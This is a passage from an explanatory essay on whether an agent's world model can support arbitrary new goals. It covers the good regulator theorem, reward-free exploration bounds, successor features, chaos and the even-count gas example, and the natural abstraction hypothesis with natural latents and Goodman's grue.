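An older result, the good regulator theorem, seems to support a similar conclusion. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that they proved something much weaker. They showed that if a regulator does its job as well as possible and adds no needless randomness, the system's state determines the regulator's output. By that standard, a device that merely copies its input to its output could count as a model.

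Wentworth's repaired version describes an agent that receives information in two stages. It first makes an observation X, which is evidence about the state S of some system. It can keep only a summary M of that observation. Later it receives a second piece of information Y, which determines the task, and it must choose its action from M and Y. The theorem gives conditions under which M has to be a model in a meaningful sense:

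- The agent always makes the best possible decision.
- The summary contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities over S, at least one task has different best actions under the two.

Under these conditions M contains an encoding of the probabilities that X implies for the states of S, and nothing else. The summary must distinguish any two observations that imply different probabilities, because some task requires different responses to them. If two observations imply the same probabilities, the best response to every later task is the same, so a summary with no unnecessary information will not distinguish them.

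For example, suppose the warehouse robot scans a sealed carton, and the scan shows a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the carton holds floor tiles. Later an order arrives, and the robot must choose between a quick lift and a careful one. The careful lift always takes 1 extra unit of time. The quick lift takes no extra time and is harmless if the carton holds pillows, but if it holds tiles, the damage is as bad as losing D units of time. The careful lift is therefore better whenever the chance of tiles exceeds 1/D.

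If D is always 2, the robot only has to remember whether the chance was above 50%, so it can treat the 60% and 90% cartons alike. If some orders have D = 1.25, the threshold for those orders is 80%, and the robot must also remember which of the two cartons it scanned. If D can take any value above 1 and scans can imply any probability, the robot must remember the exact probability. Value equivalence is similar in that a model can omit less as the number of demands on it grows.

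This is the clearest case for keeping information that has no present use. An agent that does not yet know its goal must keep everything that could matter to any goal it might receive. But those possible goals again come from a specified set, and all of them concern S. If S is the contents of the carton, the robot may forget the carton's colour, however many orders about contents it receives. The theorem therefore cannot show that preparing for one set of goals prepares an agent for a goal outside that set.

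Trained networks also satisfy the first two conditions only approximately, because they make mistakes and carry redundant information. The third fails if there are two situations that no training task distinguishes. A follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), relaxes a different requirement by allowing the outcome to be partly random. It generalises a weaker version of the theorem, in which the agent only behaves as if it had first estimated the state.

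### How much more data unforeseen goals require

Theorists have also measured how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every possible reward. In reward-free exploration, an agent explores an environment without any reward, then must produce a good plan for any reward it is given, without collecting more data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced this version of the problem for environments with S states and A actions. The agent explores in episodes of H steps, and its plan must earn a total reward within ε of the best possible.

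Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns policies for reaching each state in turn. It then collects data with a mixture of these policies, estimates the transition probabilities, and uses those estimates to plan for any reward it receives. It needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. They also prove that no method can succeed in general with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Learning to maximise one known reward takes only about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes.

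Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed the remaining gap for environments whose transition probabilities may differ from one step of an episode to the next, by proving a lower bound that matches the best known algorithm. They also studied an intermediate case, in which the reward comes from a list the agent has in advance. For small ε, and without constants and logarithmic factors, the results compare as follows.

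| What the agent knows before exploring | Episodes needed | Relative cost with 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | H³SA/ε² | 1 |
| A list that contains the reward | H³SA/ε² | about 1 |
| Nothing about the reward | H³S²A/ε² | about 10,000 |

The list can be very long, because its length only has to stay below some fixed power of the numbers of states, actions and steps. With 10,000 states, it could include 100 million rewards. Preparing for many goals is therefore easy if someone can name them beforehand, but hard if nobody has anticipated them.

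The difference comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. For one known reward, it needs only a single number, the average value of the states the action may lead to. If the reward could be anything, it needs the probabilities of all S possible next states, because a later reward may depend on exactly the combination of those probabilities that it has estimated wrongly.

These formulas also show how much more data an additional variable can require. If the robot must track one more yes-or-no property of the warehouse, and this doubles the number of states, the data needed doubles for a known reward and quadruples for arbitrary rewards. Twenty such properties would multiply the data needed by about a million for a known reward and about a trillion for arbitrary rewards. Learned world models need far less data in practice, because the formulas describe worst cases in which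 knowledge of one state reveals nothing about another. For instance, if the property of one crate has no effect on the rest, a model can learn about it separately. But an agent that tries to be ready for arbitrary goals about arbitrary variables cannot count on such regularities.

Even reward-free exploration does not require complete knowledge. Jin and colleagues show that an agent can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, such states hardly affect any plan's expected total reward. Without that limit, a goal could give a very rare state so much weight that the ignored part of the model would determine which plan is best.

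### How many goals a few features can serve

Agents can also prepare for new goals by storing a response to each one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that must act on a new reward at once, without further training or planning. The paper excludes planning with a world model because it creates behaviour that the agent did not store during training. Zero-shot methods therefore show how much an agent can prepare in advance with limited memory.

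Many of these methods build on the successor representation, a table of how often an agent following a given policy can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and adding the results gives the value of the policy. The table contains no rewards, so the agent can reuse it when the reward changes.

A table of all pairs of states is too large for most problems. Successor features replace the states with d numerical features. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to accumulate under each of a family of policies. When a reward arrives, the agent approximates it as a weighted sum of the features:

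r(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

It then applies the policy it learned for those weights. Forward-backward representations, a related method, learn the features and the predictions together by compressing the table of future visits into two smaller sets of numbers. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that both methods guarantee the best policy only for rewards that are exact weighted sums of the d features.

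That family is a small part of all possible rewards. A reward over S states is a vector of S numbers. If the numbers are random and independent, with an average of zero, the vector has no preferred direction, so approximating it with d features keeps, on average, a fraction d/S of its squared length. With 100 features and 10,000 states, the agent keeps 1% and discards the rest. Two rewards that differ only in the discarded part produce the same weights and therefore the same behaviour.

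In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) proves a corresponding result for rewards that depend on both the state and the action. The average squared error equals the number of state-action pairs minus d, whichever independent features the designers choose, so only adding more features can reduce it.

However, an agent can sometimes behave perfectly even when its features capture almost none of the reward. Touati and colleagues give the example of a circle of n positions on which the agent can step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle around the circle, are enough to reach any chosen position by the shortest route. With 10,000 positions, these features keep only 0.02% of the squared length of a reward for being at one position. But the approximated reward is still highest at that position and falls away on both sides, so the agent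 can reach it by always stepping toward higher values.

The choice of features therefore matters a great deal. Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features on 13 simulated tasks, such as running, jumping and reaching points in a maze. They used 50 features for most tasks and 100 for the maze. Forward-backward representations achieved 81% of the score of agents trained separately on each task from the same data, and the best successor features achieved 74%. These results do not conflict with the 1% calculation, because running and reaching a point are orderly goals that people chose, not random lists of numbers.

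The maze also showed that representing a variable is not always enough. The agent's x and y coordinates describe its position completely, but successor features built on them failed. A weighted sum of x and y can reward going as far as possible in some direction, but it cannot reward stopping at a point in the middle. A planner with a world model could easily have handled this goal by computing the distance to the target from the predicted coordinates, though it would have needed a new search for each goal.

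Ollivier asked which features give the best average performance when the designers know nothing about future tasks. The same features were best for all three kinds of reward he considered, which were random rewards in every state, a single goal state, and a scattering of rewarded states. In environments without randomness, the best features capture broad variations in reward across the environment if the agent gives weight to the distant future, and fine differences if it considers only the next moment. The proofs assume that the agent stays close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the ideal features.

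For a far-sighted agent with limited capacity, then, the best general preparation sacrifices goals that depend on fine detail. Suppose the agent on the circle of 10,000 positions gets a reward for standing on every tenth position. This goal is easy: the agent can walk at most five steps to a rewarded position, then keep stepping off and back on. But if its features are the 100 slowest sine and cosine waves around the circle, every weight is exactly zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to the other.

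## Goals about the exact physical state of matter

Some goals refer only to fine detail that a planner can usually ignore with little loss. The extreme case is a goal about a microstate, the complete physical state of a system, such as the position and velocity of every molecule. One example is the earlier goal of having an even number of air molecules in the left half of a room. No practical world model tracks microstates, because they contain too much information and change too quickly. An agent may still be able to achieve such a goal, but it has to change the matter first.

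### The information in a box of gas

One mole of helium is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and at room temperature and pressure it fills a box of about 25 litres. Its entropy measures how much remains unknown about the microstate when someone knows only the temperature, the pressure and the amount of gas. Chemeo's *helium*, a page of chemical data, lists the entropy as 126.15 joules per kelvin. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant and by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to bits:

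126.15 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 0.693) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits

This entropy comes to about 22 bits per atom. LeWorldModel's latent state of 192 numbers, at 32 bits each, holds about 6,000 bits, so it would have to be about 2 × 10²¹ times larger to hold the microstate. Better compression would not help, because the entropy is already the average length of the shortest possible description.

Whether the left half contains an even number of atoms depends only on which side each atom is on. That is still 6 × 10²³ bits of information, and the agent needs all of them to determine the answer.

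### How quickly an error grows

Suppose an agent had a complete model of the air in a room, except that one molecule was out of place by a small distance δ. In the model, that molecule strikes its neighbour at a slightly wrong point on a curved surface, so it bounces off at an angle that is wrong by roughly δ/d, where d is the diameter of a molecule. If the molecule then flies a distance l before its next collision, it arrives off course by about δ × l/d. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about l/d.

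In *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, Givental (2026) puts the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions at about 10⁻⁷ m and its diameter at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, so each collision multiplies the error by about 300. If the error starts at 10⁻³⁰ m, far smaller than a proton, it grows to about a fifth of a molecule's width after eight collisions and about 65 widths after nine. The model then no longer predicts which molecules will meet. An air molecule collides about five billion times a second, so nine collisions take less than two nanoseconds. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise would delay the failure by only one or two collisions.

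Givental suspects that the true factor is several times smaller than 300. But even if each collision multiplied an error by only 10, an error of 10⁻³⁵ m, the scale at which distance may stop making sense, would reach molecular size after 25 collisions, or about five nanoseconds.

No agent could start with an error that small. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows. Measuring a molecule's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, so they found the balance that minimizes the uncertainty in its path over one flight between collisions. For air, the path was still uncertain by 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m at the next collision, about 18 times the molecule's radius. Even the best possible measurement therefore can't determine which molecule it will hit next. For balls on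 a billiard table, quantum uncertainty takes about eight collisions to become important. Albrecht and Phillips assume a longer average flight than Givental does, but with Givental's value the uncertainty is still about five times a molecule's width.

Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, considers it misleading to say that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty. In a completely isolated system, quantum mechanics eventually suppresses chaos, because it blurs the ever finer structure that chaotic motion produces. He estimates that Saturn's moon Hyperion would stop tumbling chaotically after about 37 years if nothing disturbed it. Sunlight prevents this, because the impact of a single photon is enough to destroy the quantum effects that suppress chaos. A box of gas is not isolated either, so Berry's point changes the explanation for why the gas is unpredictable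 but does not make it easier to predict.

Outside disturbances would keep the agent from predicting the molecules' motion even if they behaved like perfect billiard balls. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving one gram of matter by a centimetre, far outside the solar system, would change gravity on Earth enough to put the molecules of a gas on completely different paths within a second. Givental credits Berry with a more extreme version, in which the disturbance is the gravitational pull of electrons at the edge of the visible universe. In a teaching note on chaos, Hammett puts the time for one such electron to have this effect on ordinary air at about 60 collisions, or roughly 12 nanoseconds. To predict the molecules for longer than that, an agent would have to model every electron in distant galaxies as well as the room.

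### What survives a long chain of interactions

Some facts about a gas do last. John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* gives a general account of which ones. The theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so the information Mₙ carries about M₀ can never increase along the line. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and from then on each player passes on practically all the information that is left.

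Wentworth proves that a step preserves all the remaining information about M₀ only if some function of the message has the same value before and after the step with probability 1, and that value carries everything the message reveals about M₀. Slightly unreliable steps therefore don't preserve the message over long distances. If the message is a single bit and each player passes it on correctly 99% of the time, the hundredth player has the right bit 57% of the time and the five-hundredth 50.002% of the time.

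In a gas, the successive messages are its microstates at successive moments. Wentworth gives the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box as examples of information that survives. These determine the temperature and pressure, so a temperature reading from a sealed, insulated box is still useful an hour later, while a list of molecular positions becomes useless almost at once.

A commenter under the post calls the mathematics close to a tautology, since it amounts to observing that nothing can lose information forever. The commenter also objects that the theorem gives no method for finding the conserved quantities, and that the proof covers information that stops shrinking exactly but not information that only levels off gradually. These criticisms are fair, although physicists already know what is conserved in gases. An isolated gas that obeyed Newton's laws exactly would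 never lose information, because each microstate would determine the next. The theorem applies to real gases because collisions magnify quantum uncertainty and outside disturbances.

Information can also survive in many imperfect copies. Wentworth imagines cutting two new strings to match an old one, throwing the old one away, and doing the same with each new string. Each cut adds an error, but the errors average out as the number of strings grows, so the average length remains informative about the original string however many times the process repeats. A gas makes no such copies of whether its left half holds an even number of molecules. But a person who could measure this might write down the answer, and the record could last for centuries.

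### The chance of an even count

Suppose each of N molecules is in the left half with probability p, independently of the others. Start with the number 1 and multiply it by −1 for every molecule on the left. The result is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. One molecule contributes an average factor of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, so the average result for N molecules is (1 − 2p)ᴺ. This average is also the chance of an even count minus the chance of an odd one, and the two chances add up to 1. Therefore

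P(even) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ᴺ) / 2

The same formula applies to the whispering game, because a bit arrives intact if an even number of players flip it. The results for 1,000 molecules are as follows.

| Chance that a molecule is on the left | Average number on the left | Chance of an even count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 490 | 0.5, correct to over 1,600 decimal places |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5000000008 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 |
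| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The chance moves noticeably away from one half only when the left side is almost empty. This is also true for a whole mole. To get a 91% chance, an agent would have to reduce the average number of molecules on the left to a tenth. A pump that removed all but one in a quadrillion molecules would still leave about 300 million there.

Real molecules are not quite independent, but this doesn't help the agent. If just one molecule is equally likely to be on either side regardless of where the others are, the chance of an even count is exactly one half.

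A robot in the room can open a door, turn on a heater or stack some boxes. All these actions leave the chance at one half, to far more decimal places than any computer could store, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Its world model loses nothing by omitting the molecules, because one half is the correct prediction for every such plan. A missing variable harms a planner only if the available plans differ in how they affect it. (Teaching the robot this goal from examples would be hard for a separate reason, since the position of any one molecule gives no hint of the answer.)

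*Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* is about whether the left half of a box will hold more molecules than the right. Making the left half fuller is a very different goal from making its count even. An agent that can act on the gas does not need to forecast which half will be fuller. If it keeps the right half of a box holding one mole of gas a thousandth of a degree warmer than the left, the left will hold on average about 5 × 10¹⁷ molecules more than half the total. Random variation in that number is only about 4 × 10¹¹, so the left half will practically always be fuller. Small pushes on many molecules add up toward a majority but not toward an even count, because each molecule that crosses the middle switches the count between even and odd.

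### Control by making matter orderly

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. He considers a ball that bounces between three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm. Every bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about 5, so an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. Heninger concludes that an agent cannot plan a consistently successful strategy for something it cannot predict. Yet he also says that professionals get high scores by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it predictably.

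One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* tries to refute the post by arguing that unpredictability limits an observer who only watches, while a player can keep the ball out of the chaotic region. Fast control can also compensate for poor prediction, as when a fusion reactor corrects the motion of its plasma before small disturbances grow. The reply is right that a limit on prediction does not by itself imply a limit on control, but how much control is possible still depends on how fast and precisely the agent can act.

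Rapid correction will not work for the even count. In the 25-litre box of helium, atoms cross the middle about 10²⁷ times a second. Between one crossing and the next, light travels much less than the width of a proton, so no signal from a sensor could reach a controller in time.

The agent can, however, stop the crossings by sliding an airtight wall into the middle of the box. The number of atoms on each side then stays fixed, so whether it is even becomes a lasting fact about the system. But the chance that the agent has trapped an even number is still one half. To ensure an even number, it would have to count about 3 × 10²³ moving atoms without a mistake and let one out if the total was odd.

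Counting is much easier if the atoms stay where they are. The agent could pump out the gas and replace it with a solid it has built atom by atom in rows of known length. It could then recheck any position it was unsure of, whereas a gas would have changed before the second look. An even simpler plan is to keep the left half empty, because zero is an even number. Either way, a few numbers describe everything relevant to the goal, and the world model then represents whether the count is even.

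The agent never needs to know the microstate of the original gas. It needs to know that gases are unpredictable and orderly solids are countable, which is ordinary large-scale knowledge. The LessWrong reply makes a similar point about trained agents. If one action leads into chaos and another reliably earns the maximum reward, an agent can learn to take the second without learning anything about what happens after the first.

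Energy is not the main obstacle. According to Landauer's principle, resetting one bit of unknown information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For all 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits of the helium's microstate, the minimum is

300 K × 126.15 J/K ≈ 38 kJ

The minimum energy is about 38 kilojoules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in 19 seconds. Whether the count is even or odd is only one bit, so the minimum energy for that alone is almost zero. Real equipment uses far more than the minimum, but finding, holding and counting so many individual atoms is the harder task.

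Physicists can already do this on a small scale. In September 2025, Caltech announced an array of 6,100 atoms, each held in place by laser light, as a step toward large quantum computers. It was the largest array of its kind at the time, and earlier ones had contained only hundreds of atoms. In a doctoral thesis on the work, *Scaling Neutral Atom Tweezer Arrays to 6,100 Qubits*, Manetsch (2026) describes the main challenge as adding more atoms while keeping precise control over them. A mole contains about 10²⁰ times as many atoms as the array, so reaching that number would take about 66 doublings.

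Counting must also become more accurate with every atom added. The formula for an even count applies here too, because an even number of mistakes leaves the answer right. If a camera misclassified one in every 10,000 sites as full or empty, its result for whether 6,100 sites held an even number of atoms would be correct only 65% of the time. To reach 99%, it could make no more than about one mistake in 600,000. Repeated images can achieve this if their errors are independent and the atoms stay put.

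### Statistics, moments and histories

Goals about the statistics of a gas need none of this control. A thermostat can meet a goal about temperature using a single measured number, and random differences between molecules disturb the average energy by only about one part in 10¹². *Natural Latents* points out that in an isolated gas, the average energy summarises everything about the present state that matters much later. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of chaotic systems often remain predictable when exact events do not. In Hammett's example, the flap of a butterfly's wings might move a rainy day from 30 July to 28 July, but it cannot make it snow in New York in July.

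If a goal concerns the microstate at one moment, such as an even count at noon, the agent can prepare for it. It can spend the morning removing gas and arranging atoms, and the state after noon doesn't matter. If the count only has to be even at some moment during the afternoon, the agent doesn't need to do anything, because the gas will pass through an even count an enormous number of times in the first second.

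Keeping the count even for as much of the day as possible takes more work. The gas meets this goal almost exactly half the time if left alone. An orderly arrangement can do much better, but one stray molecule makes the count odd, so the agent has to guard against leaks and keep checking. If the goal prescribes the exact path of every molecule in a gas over an hour, the agent cannot replace the gas with a solid. It would have to correct each molecule several times a nanosecond, and quantum uncertainty prevents it from even specifying exact paths.

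Goals about past microstates are also hard to verify. If the warehouse owner asks whether the left half of the room held an even number of molecules at noon yesterday, the present air contains no usable trace of the answer. Unless someone counted at noon and kept a record, neither the robot nor the owner can find out whether the robot met the goal.

Some microscopic goals remain hard even when matter is orderly. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal involved a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe, but a much smaller version is also intractable. Suppose an agent can put an atom in any site of a perfect array and wants a 256-bit hash of the arrangement to be all zeros. The agent can define the goal variable exactly and compute its present value quickly. But if the hash is secure, the agent can do no better than try arrangements one by one, which should take about 10⁷⁷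 attempts. Making the number of gas molecules even is hard because the molecules are difficult to control, whereas this goal would be just as hard for an agent that could place every atom perfectly.

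## Unnatural categories and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A goal about large, stable, visible things can still refer to something a world model lacks if it groups those things in an unusual way. For example, the warehouse owner might want certain crates kept apart under a rule that doesn't match differences in their colour, weight or contents. Whether a model contains a given category depends partly on whether good models tend to converge on the same categories. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds in the same world will come to use much the same high-level variables. If he is right, a goal stated in those variables requires no additions to a capable agent's model, whatever the agent was trained to do.

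### Three separate claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. Somebody at the bottom of a hill can use a sled's position and speed to predict when it will arrive, without knowing anything about its molecules. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that learners with many different internal designs find and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions and convergence as a mathematical one.

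One of these claims can be true while another is false. The world might have good summaries but different learners might form different ones, or learners might converge on summaries that people never use. Few people would dispute that speed and temperature summarise a rotating gear well, or that learners ignore the thermal motion of a particular atom in it. A bolder prediction is that learners will track speed and temperature separately rather than some mixture, such as speed times the square root of temperature. Human-compatibility matters most for giving an agent new goals, since people state goals in human concepts.

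*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that rejects the hypothesis, starts from a summary of it in which "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should converge. This wording is hard to test because, when two systems turn out not to share a concept, a defender can reply that the hypothesis never covered every system. A theorem specifies which models it covers, so it is easier to assess.

### A guarantee for some variables

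Wentworth and David Lorell proved such a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his could in principle work out hers.

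Suppose X₁ is a photograph of a crate's lid and X₂ is a photograph of its side. The manufacturer paints each crate a single colour, so the photographs are related. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the photographs carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each photograph alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

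If nothing else links the photographs, the crate's colour meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

Their central result is called "mediator determines redund". If Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. With two observables, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if each has a single possible value. If Λ′ could still take two values with equal probability, for example, they would differ half the time. So Λ′ can have only one value once Λ is fixed.

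Wentworth and Lorell assume both agents' latents satisfy mediation, meaning each latent fully explains how the photographs are related. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it must be a function of Bob's, however Bob arrived at his. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the agents are using the same variable under different labels.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the complete molecular states of two small regions at opposite ends of a sealed box, after the gas has settled down. At ordinary pressure, a region of 40 cubic millimetres holds about 10¹⁸ molecules, so the average energy of the molecules in either region determines the temperature to about one part in a billion. Temperature also mediates between the regions, because chaotic collisions have destroyed every other connection between them. Any agent that fully explains what the regions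 have in common must therefore have latent variables that determine the temperature, even if it has no word for it.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing only one of them. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most

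ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every possible bias equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. Let Λ′ be whether heads or tails won the first batch. Unless the coin is within about three percentage points of fair, the second batch nearly always has the same winner. Seeing the second batch therefore leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty for a fair toss.

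### Where the guarantee stops

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a variable without redundancy has no such guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent variable records the crate's colour and whether its lid is scratched. It still mediates between the photographs. Bob can use the side photograph, X₂, as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once he knows X₂, X₁ adds no information about it. But nobody could work out from the side photograph whether the lid is scratched, so Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's. The same argument applies to any variable that one of the observables does not determine.

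The converse implies only that Bob does not need to record the scratch to explain the link between these two photographs. His model may still include it, since he also sees the lid and may record scratches for some other purpose. Bob is unlikely to use a whole photograph as his latent variable when one colour is enough. A natural latent, where one exists, contains the least information of any variable that satisfies mediation, so learners with limited capacity have a reason to favour it.

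Trained models often fail to meet the theorem's conditions. The angle of a robot's hand is visible in consecutive camera frames, so a latent state that fully explained how the frames are related would have to determine the angle, but LeWorldModel's latent state mostly loses it. The state is too small to explain everything in an image, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the variables that account for the rest. A model trained only to predict reward, value and policy, such as MuZero's, need not explain its observations at all.

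A latent state can also determine a variable without representing it in a usable form. Suppose a crate has the same long serial number on its lid and side, and Bob's latent variable stores the number in a scrambled form that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. His latent determines the number, as the theorem requires, but no small readout could recover it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an encoding, but the theorem guarantees only that the latent contains the information, not that a planner can easily extract it.

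Critics of the hypothesis have also questioned the division of the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both near +1 or both near −1. The side they are on can be inferred from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles. The gap is close to zero in both cases, so the side can't be inferred from it and the redundancy disappears. Defenders reply that physics is local, so the right observables are patches of space rather than mixtures of distant patches. This is reasonable for cameras and eyes, but physicists routinely use centres of mass, so it is unclear how far the reply extends.

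Which variables count as natural also depends on how far away, and how much later, they still have to be relevant. A gear's speed is relevant to someone across the room, but noise would erase any trace of it long before it reached another galaxy.

Some everyday concepts fit the conditions poorly. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on a floor, an observer cannot tell from any one of them that there are three objects. Chairs vary enormously in appearance, but they belong to one category because a person can sit on them. An agent that never dealt with human bodies might have no use for that category, even if it could learn it quickly from an explanation.

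### Grue

Even if the hypothesis is right about most human concepts, nobody expects learners to converge on every possible category. An unnatural category can still be easy to add to an agent's goals if it has a short definition in terms the agent's model already contains.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Goodman used the word to pose a puzzle about prediction. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined later to be green, not grue.

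Suppose the warehouse owner wants as many grue crates as possible in bay 3 on New Year's Day, and counts a crate as examined if it has passed the inspection desk by then. If the robot's model tracks colours and inspections, the new objective needs a single line:

grue = (green and inspected) or (blue and not inspected)

The robot can plan for this goal immediately, by taking green crates to the desk before the deadline and keeping blue ones away, because its predictor already forecasts everything in the definition. A goal about the gear's speed times the square root of its temperature would be just as easy to add.

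Goodman also observed that the simplicity of a definition depends on the vocabulary. His word "bleen" means blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise. This dependence makes little practical difference to the robot, which needs the definition of grue only once and can use the term from then on.

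The natural latent theorem identifies a variable only up to relabelling, so it doesn't show which vocabulary is better. If a factory paints all its crates the same colour, a sample examined before the date in the definition of grue and one examined after it both reveal that colour. A speaker of the grue language learns the same thing from each sample but has to use a different word for each.

Suppose instead that the owner tosses a coin for each of 1,000 crates, writes "yes" or "no" beside its number, and wants the "yes" crates in bay 3. There will almost certainly be no rule much shorter than this arbitrary list. The robot can easily store the list, which takes up only 125 bytes, but it also has to tell every crate apart, which it cannot do if its model records only their colours and sizes. Nor can it generalise, because knowing 999 of the answers gives no clue to the last one, so teaching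 the list by example requires an example for every crate.

### Almost every category is an arbitrary list

A simple count shows how rare short definitions are. Suppose a world has 1,000 possible states, and a category is any choice of which states belong to it. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ categories. A definition of 100 bits or fewer is a string of at most 100 zeros and ones, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such strings. The fraction of categories they can define is therefore less than

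2¹⁰¹ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁹⁹

which is under one in 10²⁷⁰. Changing the vocabulary changes which categories have short definitions but cannot raise the limit. Longer definitions hardly help either. With up to 990 bits, only ten fewer than a full list needs, it is still possible to define fewer than one category in 500.

If a model gives any two of the 1,000 states the same latent state, it cannot represent the half of all possible categories that include one of them and exclude the other. If it merges ten separate pairs of states, it can represent only one category in 1,024, and if it merges all the states into 500 pairs, it can represent only one in 2⁵⁰⁰. A realistic model merges so many states that it can represent almost none of the possible categories.

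In a large enough world, no agent could store the list, however intelligent it was. A warehouse that takes 40 yes-or-no facts to describe has about a trillion states, and an arbitrary category of those states needs a list of 137 gigabytes. With 300 facts, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

Even so, an agent can sometimes achieve a goal without storing its whole definition. If the goal is only to bring about some state in the category, the agent needs to know just one reachable member. In the world with 300 facts, 300 bits are enough to specify that state. Knowing one member helps much less if the agent has to judge whatever states it encounters, or if that member becomes unreachable and the agent needs an alternative.

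Bostrom's thesis covers "more or less any" final goal. If that includes every category of states, these numbers mean that the great majority of goals are too large for any physical agent to hold. Yudkowsky's stronger version can be compatible with this because it makes an exception for goals that are intractable in themselves, and the aliens' paid worker also could not sort states by a list too large to store.

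The count matters much less for goals that people would state. An instruction of 100 English words is about 5,000 bits of plain text, so every goal that people have put into words belongs to the tiny minority with short definitions. However, an instruction is only short for an agent that has the concepts behind its words. "Put the fragile antiques on the bottom shelf" needs only a short definition in a model that already represents age and fragility. A model without those concepts would need a far longer one, built from the variables it has. Human-compatibility is therefore important even for ordinary instructions, and more so for goals that depend on human values, where translating between models is itself a problem.

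### How similar trained models have become

The theorem cannot show how closely real models resemble each other, so researchers have compared them directly. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

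One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures and language models the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The overlap rose as the models became more capable.

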